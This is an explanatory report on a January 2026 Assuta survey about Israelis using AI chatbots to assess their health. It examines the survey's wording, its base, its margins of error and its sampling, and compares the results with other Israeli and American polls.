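# The Assuta survey of January 2026 on Israelis' use of AI to assess their health

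## What did the Assuta survey find?

A January 2026 survey from Assuta Medical Centers, an Israeli hospital group, found that 54% of Israelis sometimes use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess their medical condition and 56% trust AI interpretations of diagnoses. The AI is presumably a chatbot in most cases, a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language.

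The 54% figure measures behavior, while the 56% figure measures belief. They also concern somewhat different things. A person can assess a condition that no doctor has looked at yet, but "interpretations of diagnoses" suggests that the AI is explaining an existing diagnosis.

Searches in Hebrew and English found neither a release from Assuta nor a news report of the results, so this report does not include the polling firm, sample size, interview dates, question wording, further results or any comment by Assuta.

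### Assuta and Israeli health care

Assuta is a largely private hospital group. Its main hospital is in Ramat HaHayal, a district of Tel Aviv, and it has other hospitals and clinics around Israel. People go there mostly for planned care, such as a scan or an operation with a surgeon of their choice, and pay through private insurance or out of pocket.

The group also has close ties to the public system. Its owner is Maccabi, one of the four health funds, the non-profit organisations that insure and treat all Israeli residents. Maccabi is the second-largest of the four, according to ynetnews' *War stress shows in PTSD spike and rising smoking, new data reveals*. Assuta also runs a public hospital, Samson Assuta Ashdod, which opened in the port city of Ashdod in 2017. It has an emergency department, treats patients under the state insurance scheme and is affiliated with Ben-Gurion University.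 Some Assuta doctors do research on AI. *Assessing Generative Pretrained Transformers (GPT) in Clinical Decision-Making*, whose first author is Adi Lahat, a gastroenterologist at Ashdod and at Sheba Medical Center near Tel Aviv, compares two of the models that have powered ChatGPT.

The organisation behind the survey sells private care, belongs to a public insurer and runs a public emergency department. It also has a stake in medical AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Assuta, Microsoft develop AI doctors' assistant to transcribe, document visits* describes a system that the group was building in August 2026.

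Israel has had universal health insurance since 1995, when the National Health Insurance Law came into force. Every resident chooses one of four health funds (Clalit, Maccabi, Meuhedet and Leumit), and a fund may not turn an applicant away because of age or illness. The state decides which treatments, tests and medicines all four must provide and pays for them mainly through a health tax and the general budget. Patients also pay modest charges. The funds employ or contract with family doctors and specialists and run their own clinics, so for most people the insurer and the local doctor's office are the same organisation.

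Blood tests and scans usually go through the fund too, and the fund holds the results, which members can read online. According to a promotional item in The Jerusalem Post, members use Meuhedet's app to look up test results, medical documents and doctors' appointments. This has some bearing on the survey because a patient can open a lab report full of abbreviations and numbers on a phone, perhaps before a doctor has explained it, and paste it into a chatbot in a few seconds.

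Israelis can also get private care through supplementary insurance from the funds, policies from commercial insurers, or by paying for it themselves. Hadar (2026) reports in *מיליון ישראלים חיכו יותר מחודש לרופא מומחה* ("A million Israelis waited more than a month for a specialist") that, according to the official social survey, 1.2 million people in a country of about ten million had turned to private medicine, mainly to get an earlier appointment.

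Israelis are nonetheless largely satisfied with their family doctors. Official statistics put satisfaction at 96%, according to Walla's *הישראלים אוהבים את הרופאים שלהם. אבל לא מאמינים במערכת הבריאות* (2026) ("Israelis love their doctors. But they don't believe in the health system"). The same article describes falling trust in the public system and a rush to buy private insurance. The Taub Center (2025), an Israeli institute for social policy research, credits the public system with responding relatively well throughout the war that began in October 2023. But it also finds that investment is insufficient, and cites the neglect of the family care centres and the school health service as examples.

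The Israelis the survey describes therefore had health insurance and, usually, a family doctor they liked. For most of them, a chatbot adds to medical care they already have.

### What a chatbot does with a health question

Every chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that its developer has trained on large amounts of text. The training consists mainly of one exercise, repeated an enormous number of times. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and is then adjusted slightly depending on how far off the prediction was. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, adds one piece to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to a question with an answer rather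 than, say, more questions of the same kind.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she has had a dull pain under her right ribs since yesterday, and that it is worse after meals. In the model's training text, similar descriptions appear near discussions of gallstones, indigestion and strained muscles, so the model will likely list such causes. A current chatbot will usually add warning signs, such as fever or yellowing skin, and may ask how strong the pain is or whether she has had it before. Nobody has examined her abdomen or taken her temperature, so the answer depends on the model's training, anything the program looks up on the web, and what she chose to type.

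A pasted test result works differently because the input is more exact. If a laboratory report shows ferritin at 9, with a normal range that begins at 15, the chatbot can explain that ferritin reflects the body's store of iron, that 9 is below the normal range, and that common causes include heavy periods, pregnancy, diet and slow bleeding in the gut. Most of that is textbook knowledge and holds for anyone with the same number. But which cause applies to this patient depends on facts that the report does not contain. A normal number can also mislead. Inflammation raises ferritin, so a patient with an infection may be short of iron and still show a value within the range. A doctor with the file open would see the infection, but a chatbot given only the ferritin result would have to raise the possibility unprompted.

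Dan Zeltzer, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, distinguished sharply between purpose-built medical AI and models like those behind ChatGPT. He told ynetnews in *AI beats doctors in accuracy of diagnoses and treatment, study finds* that the latter were "built to generate plausible-sounding responses, not to assess probabilities or medical accuracy". This is a fair account of their basic training, and it explains why a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. It fits the chatbots of 2026 less well, because developers now also train their models to work through a problem in steps before answering, and many chatbots can search the web and read a photograph of a document. Deciding whether the result is good enough for a patient to rely on takes experiments, not just knowledge of the training method.

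In a May 2026 survey by the Geocartography Research Institute for the Israel Internet Association, 88% of the public used ChatGPT, up about three points from 2025, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Among people aged 55 and over, 82% used it, compared with 90% of those aged 18 to 34. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they show only how many people could easily ask a chatbot a health question.

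### Three kinds of health question

"Assessing my medical condition" can cover at least three different acts: asking what a symptom means, asking for an explanation of a test result or diagnosis, and asking whether to see a doctor at all. The ynet article *מהתייעצות על תסמינים ועד להחלטות רפואיות* ("From consulting about symptoms to medical decisions") (Yofe, 2026) begins with a similar division, reporting that more and more people use AI to understand symptoms, to get medical information and even to make decisions about their treatment.

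A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom does so before any professional is involved. She has a sensation she can't name and has to decide which details to type. If she doesn't know that a detail matters, she may never mention it. The chatbot typically lists several possible causes, some harmless and some not, and she has to judge which one fits.

When patients ask AI about a test result or a diagnosis, a laboratory has already measured something or a doctor has already reached a conclusion, and they want it explained in plain words. Jacob Sosna, president of Israel's academy of scientific medicine, had this use in mind when he told Yofe that "Dr. Chat" is the new and more advanced version of "Dr. Google". He said it makes medical terms understandable and gives information in simple language, but that not every answer is accurate or suits the user's own situation. An explanation can make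 a trivial deviation sound alarming or a serious one sound routine, but the patient can check it against the original document and, usually, with the doctor who ordered the test.

People deciding whether to seek care are doing what medical staff call triage, which means judging how urgently a person needs care and whether to provide it at home, at a clinic or in an emergency department. The answer leads directly to acting or not acting, and mistakes in either direction do harm. Someone reassured by a chatbot may stay at home with a heart attack, and someone frightened by it may spend a night in an emergency department with a cold. Zeltzer gave ynetnews an example that involved a different type of medical AI but applies equally to a chatbot that receives only text. A patient with COVID-19 reports shortness of breath, and the AI refers him to the emergency department. A doctor who heard the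 same complaint on a video call might see that he is breathing without effort and only has a blocked nose.

One conversation can include all three. A man sees a low ferritin value in his health fund's app and asks a chatbot what it means. He then says he has been tired for weeks and asks whether the two are connected, and finally whether it can wait until after the holidays. If a pollster later asked him whether he uses AI to assess his medical condition, he would say yes. So would a woman who has only ever asked a chatbot to translate a radiologist's report into everyday language.

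Surveys that ask about each use separately get quite different numbers. The polling company SSRS conducted one in the United States for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), in the same month as Assuta's. It found that 62% used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek medical care, 44% to have test results or a diagnosis explained, 25% to compare treatments or make a treatment decision, and 20% to prepare for an appointment. The 62% item still combines two acts, understanding a symptom and deciding whether to see a doctor.

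Assuta's 54% could include any of the three acts, in unknown proportions. If "interpretations of diagnoses" means that AI explains what a doctor has found, the 56% seems to apply mainly to the explanation of results and diagnoses. The phrase could also refer to diagnoses that the AI itself proposes from a list of symptoms, and trusting those is much bolder. Someone might reasonably trust a chatbot to explain the term "iron deficiency" but not to decide that he has it.

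## How much can the 54% and 56% figures bear?

A survey percentage depends on what the pollster asked, who answered and how many did. Assuta's questionnaire and sample details have not been found, but surveys with published methods show roughly how much these factors can change a figure.

### What "sometimes" and "trust" can mean

"Sometimes" may have been one answer on a scale from "never" to "often", or it may be shorthand used by whoever wrote up the results for everyone who has ever used AI this way. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked 5,111 US adults how often they got health information from AI chatbots. Seven percent answered "often" or "extremely often", 15% "sometimes", 18% "rarely" and 59% "never". The answers from "sometimes" upwards add up to 22%, and including "rarely" raises the total to 40%.

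Even a figure that sounds like regular use can include people who rarely use AI. According to Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*, 52% of US adults had used an AI tool for health information in the year to June 2025, but 21% had done so only once or twice. Assuta's 54% could include both a man who once asked ChatGPT about a rash and a woman who consults it weekly about her diabetes.

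The breadth of "assess" also matters, because a broad question can produce a much higher figure than a narrow one. A June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) gave chatbot users a list of eight health-related reasons for using one. Half used chatbots to figure out what was causing symptoms, 39% to understand lab results and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor. But about 68% (1,306 of 1,919 users, before any statistical adjustment) gave at least one of the eight reasons.

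Measured trust depends heavily on which answers the pollster counts as trust. When Pasquini and colleagues asked people who get health information from chatbots how accurate it was, only 18% chose "extremely" or "very" accurate, as Healthcare Dive reported. Including those who chose "somewhat accurate" raises the share to 76%, the figure in CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*. Assuta's 56% could be mostly people who firmly believe AI's explanations or mostly people who find them good enough to be worth reading.

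### Everyone, or only AI users?

Headlines often leave out the base of a percentage, which is the group it describes, such as all adults or only those who use AI. The headline of Trabelsi Hadad (2026), *78% שואלים על בריאות, רק 25% כותבים קוד* ("78% ask about health, only 25% write code"), presents figures from an Israeli study as facts about how Israelis use AI. The Yeshiva World's *AI RELIANCE* (2026) makes clear that the 78% is a share of Israelis who had used AI tools in the previous month. The US health research organisation KFF handled this better, reporting that 41% of people who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information and adding that this meant 13% of the public.

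The Ohio State University survey of January 2026, which asked about different uses of AI separately, shows how much it can matter when a percentage is reported without its base. The polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,007 US adults in English between January 16 and 20, 977 online and 30 by telephone. SSRS drew them from a panel it recruits by random selection, then weighted their answers, counting some more and others less so that the sample matches the adult population.

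Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reported in its press release that 51% "of adults surveyed" had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. The presenter of the university's video, *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026), gave the figure as "half of Americans".

The 51% is almost certainly a share of people who use AI, not of all adults. Only 51% of US adults ever use an AI chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's June survey, and in February it was 49%. If the university's version were correct, nearly every US chatbot user would have made an important health decision without a professional. One objection is that "AI" is broader than "chatbot", since some respondents may count the AI summaries above search results.

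A second survey largely removes that objection. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* found in February and March 2026 that 32% of US adults were turning to AI for health information and advice of any kind. About three-quarters of its respondents came from the same SSRS panel as Ohio State's. The share of people who rely on AI for important health decisions can hardly be larger than the share who use it for health at all. Even with Verasight's much higher figure of 52%, nearly everyone who had ever asked AI about health would need to have made an important decision based on it.

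The survey's figures for particular uses, such as the 62% who used AI to understand symptoms, also make sense only as shares of AI users. CIDRAP presents them that way, as does AuntMinnie's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds*, which limits them to people who used AI for health-related purposes. But both outlets repeat the 51% as a share of all respondents.

If the 51% refers to everyone who uses AI, which is about half of adults, then roughly a quarter of US adults relied on AI in this way. If it refers only to people who use AI for health, who are 32% of adults according to KFF, the share is about a sixth. On either reading, the university overstated the figure in its wording by a factor of two or three.

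The same mistake would matter less for Assuta's 54%, because AI use is common in Israel. In the Israel Internet Association's May 2026 survey, 88% of the public used ChatGPT, and 54% of that group would be about 48% of the public. The mistake could matter far more for the trust figure.

The Ohio State survey also found that the share of US adults open to AI being part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% by January 2026. The share who believed AI can make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Ravi Tripathi, the medical center's chief health informatics officer, attributes the decline to the usual hype cycle of a new technology and expects openness to rise again within two to five years. Neither question was about chatbots that patients consult on their own, and someone who dislikes a hospital using AI on her scans may still ask ChatGPT to explain the report.

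### How many Israelis both use AI and trust it?

Suppose Assuta's pollster asked everyone both questions. Of every 100 respondents, 54 sometimes use AI to assess their condition and 56 trust AI interpretations of diagnoses. At one extreme, all 46 non-users trust these interpretations, which leaves only 10 users who do. At the other, all 54 users trust them. So between 10% and 54% of respondents both use AI this way and trust it, and trust among users could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

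If the pollster asked only users about trust, then the people who said they trust AI interpretations are 56% of 54%, or about 30% of the public. The other 70% would include users who don't trust AI and non-users whom the pollster didn't ask. A headline that "56% of Israelis" trust AI interpretations would then be wrong.

More people can trust AI than use it, because some who trust it may have no reason to use it. A healthy person may never have needed to ask, and someone who likes their doctor may not want to. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* describes a 2026 study of 1,043 Americans in which 44% trusted AI in health care but only 14% used it for health. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* reports that 88% of users trusted it, compared with 38% of non-users. Because non-users outnumbered users about six to one, they made up nearly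 three-quarters of the people who trusted AI.

Those American figures allow a rough guess at where the share of Israelis who both use and trust AI might fall between 10% and 54%. If 38% of Israeli non-users also trusted AI, they would account for about 17 of the 56 people in every 100 who trust it. The other 39 would be users, so a little over 70% of users would trust AI. This is only an illustration, since Israeli non-users may feel quite differently and the American question was about AI in health care generally. A cross-tabulation of Assuta's two questions would give the actual figure.

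### The margin of error

Pollsters question a sample, and chance alone can make the sample differ from the public. The margin of error is the range within which a survey figure may differ from the true one for that reason. For a random sample, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the survey figure as a fraction and n is the number of people who answered. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster drew many random samples and worked out the range each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value.

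Assuta's sample size is unknown, so the two sizes used here are illustrations. With 500 respondents, the margin of error for 54% would be about 4.4 points either way, giving a range from 49.6% to 58.4%. With 1,000 respondents, it would be about 3.1 points, giving a range from 50.9% to 57.1%. Only the larger sample would support the statement that most Israelis sometimes use AI to assess their condition, and only narrowly.

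If only users answered the trust question, its margin of error would be wider. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 540 users, giving the 56% figure a margin of about 4.2 points. A sample of 500 would contain about 270 users, and the margin would be nearly 6 points.

The two-point gap between trust and use is also too small to be reliable. In the illustration above, where 39% of Israelis both used AI and trusted it, the gap's margin of error would be about 3.6 points with 1,000 respondents, so use could easily be as common as trust, or a little more common.

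Real surveys are usually less precise than the formula suggests. For Ohio State's 1,007 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 3.1 points, but SSRS reported 3.5, about the margin for a simple random sample of 780. Such differences usually come from weighting, which counts some answers more than others and so makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people. Verasight's survey of 490 respondents had a margin of 5.4 points, compared with 4.4 from the formula, so it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 330.

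The drop in openness that Ohio State found, from 52% to 42%, is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. If the 2024 survey was about as precise as the 2026 one, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, half the size of the drop.

### Who joins an online panel?

All these calculations assume a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Much Israeli polling relies instead on online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires for small rewards. The pollster invites members until the sample matches the population on chosen traits, such as sex and age. This can make the sample representative in the usual sense, but the chosen traits rarely include willingness to try new software.

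A panel of this kind probably overstates AI use. Its members are all online and comfortable enough there to answer surveys for fun or a little money, so they are more likely than other people to have tried a chatbot. Weighting only partly corrects this. If a sample has too few people over 70, the pollster can count each of them more heavily, but a 75-year-old on an online panel is probably a keener computer user than most people that age.

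Pew Research Center's June survey gives some idea of the effect, even though Pew recruits its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone. Of its 3,488 respondents, 1,919 (55%) used chatbots, and weighting lowered the figure to 51%.

Older people are one of three groups in Israel that need particular care in a survey. They are harder to reach online, and Trabelsi Hadad reports that young Israelis use AI much more than older ones. Some surveys leave out the oldest people entirely. Assuta's owner, Maccabi, surveyed 1,100 people aged 20 to 75, which Globes' *Health survey* calls a representative sample. People over 75 have more illnesses than any other age group, so a health survey misses a good deal by omitting them.

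The ultra-Orthodox, roughly one in seven Israelis, are another group that online panels tend to miss. Many of their rabbis restrict internet use, and many families have filtered connections or phones that only make calls. Those who join a panel are likely to use the internet more than others in their communities, so even a sample with the right number of ultra-Orthodox respondents may overstate how many of them consult a chatbot.

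Arab citizens make up about a fifth of the population, and a questionnaire only in Hebrew will mainly reach those who read Hebrew comfortably. Some Israeli polls interview only Jewish adults, and others recruit Arab respondents separately. If Assuta's sample left out Arab citizens, its result would describe only Jewish Israelis. The direction of this error is harder to guess, because Arab citizens are younger on average than Jewish ones, which would make them more likely to use AI, but those a Hebrew panel misses may also have less education or live further from the big cities.

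Suppose, for illustration, that a panel misses 15% of adults and that only 20% of those missed adults use AI to assess their health. If the survey correctly finds 54% among everyone else, the true figure for all adults would be about 49%. That five-point error is larger than the sampling margin for 1,000 people, and interviewing 10,000 people from the same panel would not reduce it.

### Does it matter that Assuta paid?

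Assuta has a commercial reason to welcome public trust in medical AI. The assistant it is developing with Microsoft would summarise a patient's file before an appointment, transcribe the conversation and draft a report for the doctor to correct. According to The Jerusalem Post, the assistant could save hundreds of hours of doctors' work each month, based on the project's targets, and shorter visits could let clinics see more patients. Patients who already trust AI to explain a diagnosis might object less to such a system.

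A hospital group earns money when people see a specialist and gains nothing when they settle for a chatbot's answer. Assuta could use a high figure to present itself as modern or to warn people against treating themselves.

A sponsor can influence a survey's results without falsifying anything, for example by choosing favorable wording, asking about trust just after reminding people how useful AI can be, or publishing only the two most striking answers out of twenty. The full questionnaire, with the questions in order and the results for each, would show most of this. Assuta's interest in the results is a good reason to want it, but not evidence that the 54% and 56% figures are wrong.

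Other health care providers have published figures that do little to promote AI. Ohio State's medical center announced that openness to AI in care had fallen by ten points, and the only number it seems to have inflated was an alarming one. Even Maccabi, which owns Assuta and so shares its commercial interests, found in its own survey that only 32% of Israelis turned to AI tools for medical information and 21% said they trusted them, according to The Yeshiva World's *MENTAL HEALTH CRISIS*.

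## Do other surveys agree?

In other Israeli surveys, the share of people who take health questions to AI ranges from 32% to 78%. In most American surveys, it is about a third. Assuta's 54% is near the middle of the Israeli range. Most of the variation comes from differences in who answered, what period the question covered and how the pollster worded it.

### The Maccabi survey of late 2025

Maccabi, which owns Assuta, ran the survey closest in time to Assuta's. It questioned 1,100 people aged 20 to 75 in October and November 2025, immediately after the ceasefire in Gaza. Maccabi has run similar surveys for years to follow how Israelis see their own health, and most of the results concern sleep, exercise, smoking and mental distress. The survey also asked where people get medical information. According to Globes, 55% named a general web search and 50% named doctors and other medical staff,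 followed by health fund websites and family and friends. AI tools were at 32%, ahead of social media at 27%.

Globes says people turn to web search "first and foremost", but the four percentages add up to 164%, so many respondents must have named more than one source. Some of the 32% who named AI may use it as a minor addition to Google and the family doctor.

The figure may also leave out people who get medical information from AI without setting out to. Search engines often show an AI-written summary above the links, and people who read these summaries would probably tell a pollster that they search the web. Since 55% reported using web search, this group could be large.

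According to Globes, Maccabi's 21% for trust covers only people who trust AI's medical recommendations "to a very high degree", and another 40% trust them to a moderate degree. Together the two groups make 61%, slightly more than the 56% in Assuta's survey. The two surveys could therefore have found similar levels of trust, if Assuta's pollster counted moderate trust as trust.

Globes does not say whether everyone answered the trust question. If everyone did, at least 29 of every 100 respondents trust AI's recommendations at least moderately without using AI for medical information, because 61 trust them and only 32 use it. If only users answered, the users who trust them at least moderately make up about 20% of the public. Maccabi's question about recommendations also probably required more trust than a question about interpreting a diagnosis, because a recommendation tells a patient what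 to do, while an interpretation may only tell her what a term means.

### The study by Shenkar and its partners

In November 2026 four organisations published a study of how Israelis find information. They were Shenkar, a college of engineering and design near Tel Aviv; Wikimedia Israel, which supports the Hebrew Wikipedia; the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy research institute at the Technion in Haifa; and the Israel Internet Association. Trabelsi Hadad reported that the study used a nationally representative sample of 1,226 Jewish and Arab adults.

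Health was one item on a list of possible uses for AI. Among Israelis who had used AI in the previous month, 85% used it to satisfy their curiosity, 78% to get answers about health, 71% to understand concepts, 70% for tips and advice, 55% for news and current affairs, and 25% to write computer code.

The researchers also found that only 53% of people knew AI can give false information, and about 38% check its answers against other sources. Half believed its answers are based on up-to-date information, and 41% believed it usually provides accurate facts. The 38% covers answers on any subject, and people may well check health answers more often than others.

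Awareness of errors was higher among people aged 18 to 34 (61%) than among those aged 55 and over (41%), and higher among Jewish respondents (59%) than among Arab respondents (29%). In general, the groups that use AI less also know less about its limits.

The figure was 59% among Jewish respondents and 29% among Arab respondents. For the overall result to be 53%, Arab respondents must have counted for about a fifth of the total (0.8 × 59 + 0.2 × 29 = 53), which is about their share of the population. A poll of Jewish adults alone would have been six points too high for Israel as a whole. If Assuta's pollster left out Arab citizens, its figures could be wrong by a similar amount.

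Wikimedia Israel has a stake in one part of the study, which compared AI with Wikipedia. 29% preferred information from AI and 28% preferred information from Wikipedia. Among people who use them daily, 49% had high trust in AI and 53% in Wikipedia. The Yeshiva World adds that 73% thought AI had improved the way they search and learn, and 2% thought it had made it worse. AI had replaced search engines altogether for 14%.

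Many others use AI through search engines. *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that 28% rely on AI-written summaries alone. Some of them may have told Maccabi's pollster that they get their medical information from a web search.

### Can 32%, 54% and 78% all be right?

The 78% needs converting before anyone can compare it with Assuta's figure, because it leaves out everyone who had not used AI in the previous month. The Jerusalem Post dropped this condition and gave the 78% as a share of all respondents. For the whole adult population, the calculation is

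share of adults who ask AI about health = 78% × share of adults who used AI that month

The answer is 54% if about 69% of adults used AI that month, since 54 / 78 = 0.69. This leaves out anyone who asks AI about health but didn't use it that month.

The study's own share of past-month users would show how close this is. Without it, the best guide is the Israel Internet Association's index for 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that 70% of Israelis in the index used AI daily or several times a week and 11% did not use it at all. The remaining 19% may or may not have used it in the past month, so the share of past-month users was between 70% and 89%. Multiplying by 78% gives a range of 55% to 69% of adults.

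The lower half of that range seems more likely. In the study by Shenkar and its partners, almost three in four people aged 55 and over used AI at least sometimes. CTech's *ChatGPT reaches 88% usage in Israel, beating Instagram* reported that 82% of the same age group used ChatGPT, not counting other AI tools, in the Internet Association's survey of May 2026. The Shenkar sample apparently contains fewer AI users, at least among older people. If it contains fewer overall, the share of adults who ask AI about health would be lower too.

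Even so, the study fits Assuta's 54% quite well. One would expect its figure to be somewhat higher than Assuta's, because getting answers about health covers more than assessing one's own condition. A woman who asks which vegetables contain iron, or what her father's new tablets are for, counts toward the 78% but has not assessed her own health. The study also came out ten months after Assuta's survey, and use may have grown in that time.

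Maccabi's 32% is much harder to reconcile with Assuta's 54%. Maccabi's figure is a share of all respondents, and so is Assuta's if its pollster put the question to everyone. Chance cannot explain the 22-point gap, since the margin of error for 32% in a random sample of 1,100 is about 2.8 points. Maccabi also left out people over 75, who use AI less than others, which should have raised its figure.

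The surveys were also only two or three months apart. Even if Israelis' use of AI for health was doubling every year, the fastest rate in any survey described here, three months of growth would have raised 32% to about 38%, leaving 16 points unexplained.

Read literally, the wording makes the gap harder to explain. People who use AI to assess their condition are also using it to get medical information, so Maccabi's share should be at least as high as Assuta's. The kind of question probably matters more. Maccabi's respondents seem to have answered a general question about where they turn for medical information, with AI as one of several possible answers. A man who has asked ChatGPT about a sore knee twice this year might name only Google and his doctor. If a pollster asked him directly whether he ever uses AI to assess his condition, he would remember the knee and say "sometimes".

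On this reading, Maccabi's 32% is closer to the share of Israelis who regard AI as one of their usual sources of medical information, and Assuta's 54% is closer to the share who have used it now and then, so both can be right. The lower figure is the better guide to how many Israelis depend on AI for their health.

### What the Bezeq report adds

Bezeq, Israel's largest telecommunications company, surveyed 4,280 Israelis aged 13 and over for the 2026 edition of its annual report on internet use, working with the research firms Kantar and Fireside AI. Wolman (2026), in *לא רק כלי עבודה* ("Not just a work tool"), reports that 44% of people aged 60 and over act on health recommendations from AI.

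The 44% figure is surprisingly high for an age group that uses AI less than younger people do. If it describes everyone over 60, then more than 44% of them must have asked AI about health, since some will have asked and done nothing. That would make Assuta's 54% for the whole population look unremarkable, or even low. But if it describes only those over 60 who use AI, the share of the whole age group is smaller. "Act on" can also mean anything from drinking more water to stopping a medicine.

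Accounts of the report also differ on what its best-known number, 96%, measures. Wolman gives it as the share of Israeli households that AI chatbots have reached, while Hatan (2026), in a Globes article on the same report, gives it as the share of Israelis who use AI. The household share can be higher, because a household counts even if only one teenager in it uses ChatGPT. The household version fits the other surveys better, since 12% of the public did not use ChatGPT in May and about a quarter of those aged 55 and over in the Shenkar sample did not use AI.

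Bezeq's results show how low the trust figure falls when the question is strict. About 15% of Israelis trust AI tools fully, according to Hatan. In Maccabi's survey, 21% had very high trust in AI's medical recommendations, and in the study by Shenkar and its partners, 41% thought AI usually gets its facts right. Assuta's result was 56%, and Maccabi's rises to 61% when moderate trust is included. The questions cover different subjects, but the order of the results is what one would expect if Israelis held fairly stable views and each pollster used a different threshold for trust. Assuta's figure is near the top of the range, so it probably includes many people whose trust is moderate.

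People can also tell a pollster that they do not trust AI and still follow its advice. In the Bezeq survey, 34% tended to accept AI's recommendations even when they doubted them, and 42% settled for the first answer without examining it closely.

### The KFF poll in the United States

KFF's poll of early 2026 is the most detailed American survey on the subject. SSRS interviewed 1,343 adults for it between February 24 and March 2, in English and Spanish, online and by telephone. The margin of error was 3 points for the whole sample and 6 points for the 458 people who had used AI for health.

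In the past year, 32% of adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information or advice. 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health, with many asking about both. Over the same period, 80% had sought such information from a health professional and 68% from a search engine. About as many had used social media as AI.

KFF also asked about particular uses, which Assuta's published figures do not separate. Of all adults, 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a physical condition, 19% to have a test result or diagnosis explained, 19% to understand and compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. These figures imply that among the 29% of adults who asked about physical health, more than nine in ten looked up symptoms or conditions, about two-thirds had results or diagnoses explained, and just over half asked for help deciding whether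 to seek care.

If Israelis divided their questions as Americans do, Assuta's 54% would include about 50 percentage points who look up symptoms or conditions, 35 who have results explained and 30 who ask whether they need a doctor. The proportions in Israel may well differ, but the American figures make it unlikely that nearly all of the 54% only want a medical term translated.

Wanting quick or immediate information or support was the most common major reason, given by 65% of health users. Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional (41%), feeling more comfortable looking up health topics in private (36%), receiving test results before they could discuss them with anyone (28%), cost (19%), and having no regular provider or no available appointment (18%). Feeling that AI's information was as reliable as a professional's was a major reason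 for 18% and at least a minor reason for 65%.

Difficulty getting care matters much more to some groups than others. Among health users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% could not afford to see a professional. Use for mental health was also higher among people without insurance (30%, compared with 14% of those with it) and people under 30 (28%, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over).

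In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of people who asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, and neither did 58% of those who asked about mental health. They did not necessarily go without care they needed, since many health questions do not require a doctor.

Privacy worries seem to have had a limited effect on what people did. Of those who used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. Among all adults under 30, whether or not they used AI for health, 19% had done so. Of the people who had uploaded such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy, but only a quarter were very concerned.

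Among people who had asked AI about physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. In the same group, 69% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not asked it about physical health.

These two percentages imply that about a third of American adults trust AI on health (0.29 × 69 + 0.71 × 18 = 33). If 54% of Israelis were users, and Israeli users and non-users trusted AI as much as their American counterparts, the overall Israeli figure would be 46% (0.54 × 69 + 0.46 × 18). Greater use alone would account for 13 of the 23 points between the American figure and Assuta's trust figure of 56%. The other ten points could come from a more mildly worded question, greater trust among Israelis, or both.

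Trust may also lead to use, rather than the other way around. People who already believe AI is reliable are more likely to try it, and those who get a poor answer may stop. A single poll cannot separate these effects.

### How fast is use growing?

Rock Health, an American firm that invests in and advises digital health companies, surveyed 8,000 US adults in December 2025. It found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health questions, double the 16% of a year earlier, according to HLTH's *Rock Health Survey Highlights Surge in AI Health Use* (2026). Use was highest among Millennials (48%) and Generation Z (45%), and did not differ meaningfully by income or education.

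Of these users, 74% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used one from a hospital or other care provider, and 4% one from an insurer. After using AI, 81% had taken some action, which could be changing a habit, seeing a professional or just looking for more information.

KFF's polls show slower growth. In June 2024, 17% of US adults, and a quarter of those under 30, used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024). By May 2026, the overall monthly figure had risen to 29% in a new sample of 2,480 adults. That is growth of about a third per year, whereas Rock Health's figures show a doubling.

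Part of the difference may come from Rock Health's starting point. Its 16% for late 2024 counts everyone who had used a chatbot for health, so it should be higher than KFF's figure for monthly users about six months before, but it is slightly lower. Either Rock Health's 2024 survey counted too few people or KFF's counted too many, and if Rock Health's figure was too low, the doubling is exaggerated. Rock Health also has a business interest in a growing market, although its 32% for December 2025 is the same as KFF's figure for the following February and March.

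The other 71% of adults in KFF's May 2026 poll used AI for health information only "occasionally" or "never". A headline writer could truthfully report either that monthly use has nearly doubled in two years or that seven in ten Americans rarely or never use AI this way. Someone who answered "occasionally" might well have been counted in Assuta's 54%, since Assuta's "sometimes" means much the same thing.

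In Israel, the evidence on growth concerns AI use in general. Bezeq put AI use at 48% of the public in 2023. Wolman describes the 2026 figure of 96% as a doubling, but if that figure counts households, the increase among individuals was smaller. In the Internet Association's surveys, ChatGPT use was close to its ceiling and rose only three points between 2025 and 2026, while use of Google's Gemini rose from 49% to 73%. Daily use of ChatGPT fell from 46% to 35%, perhaps because some people moved part of their questions to Gemini.

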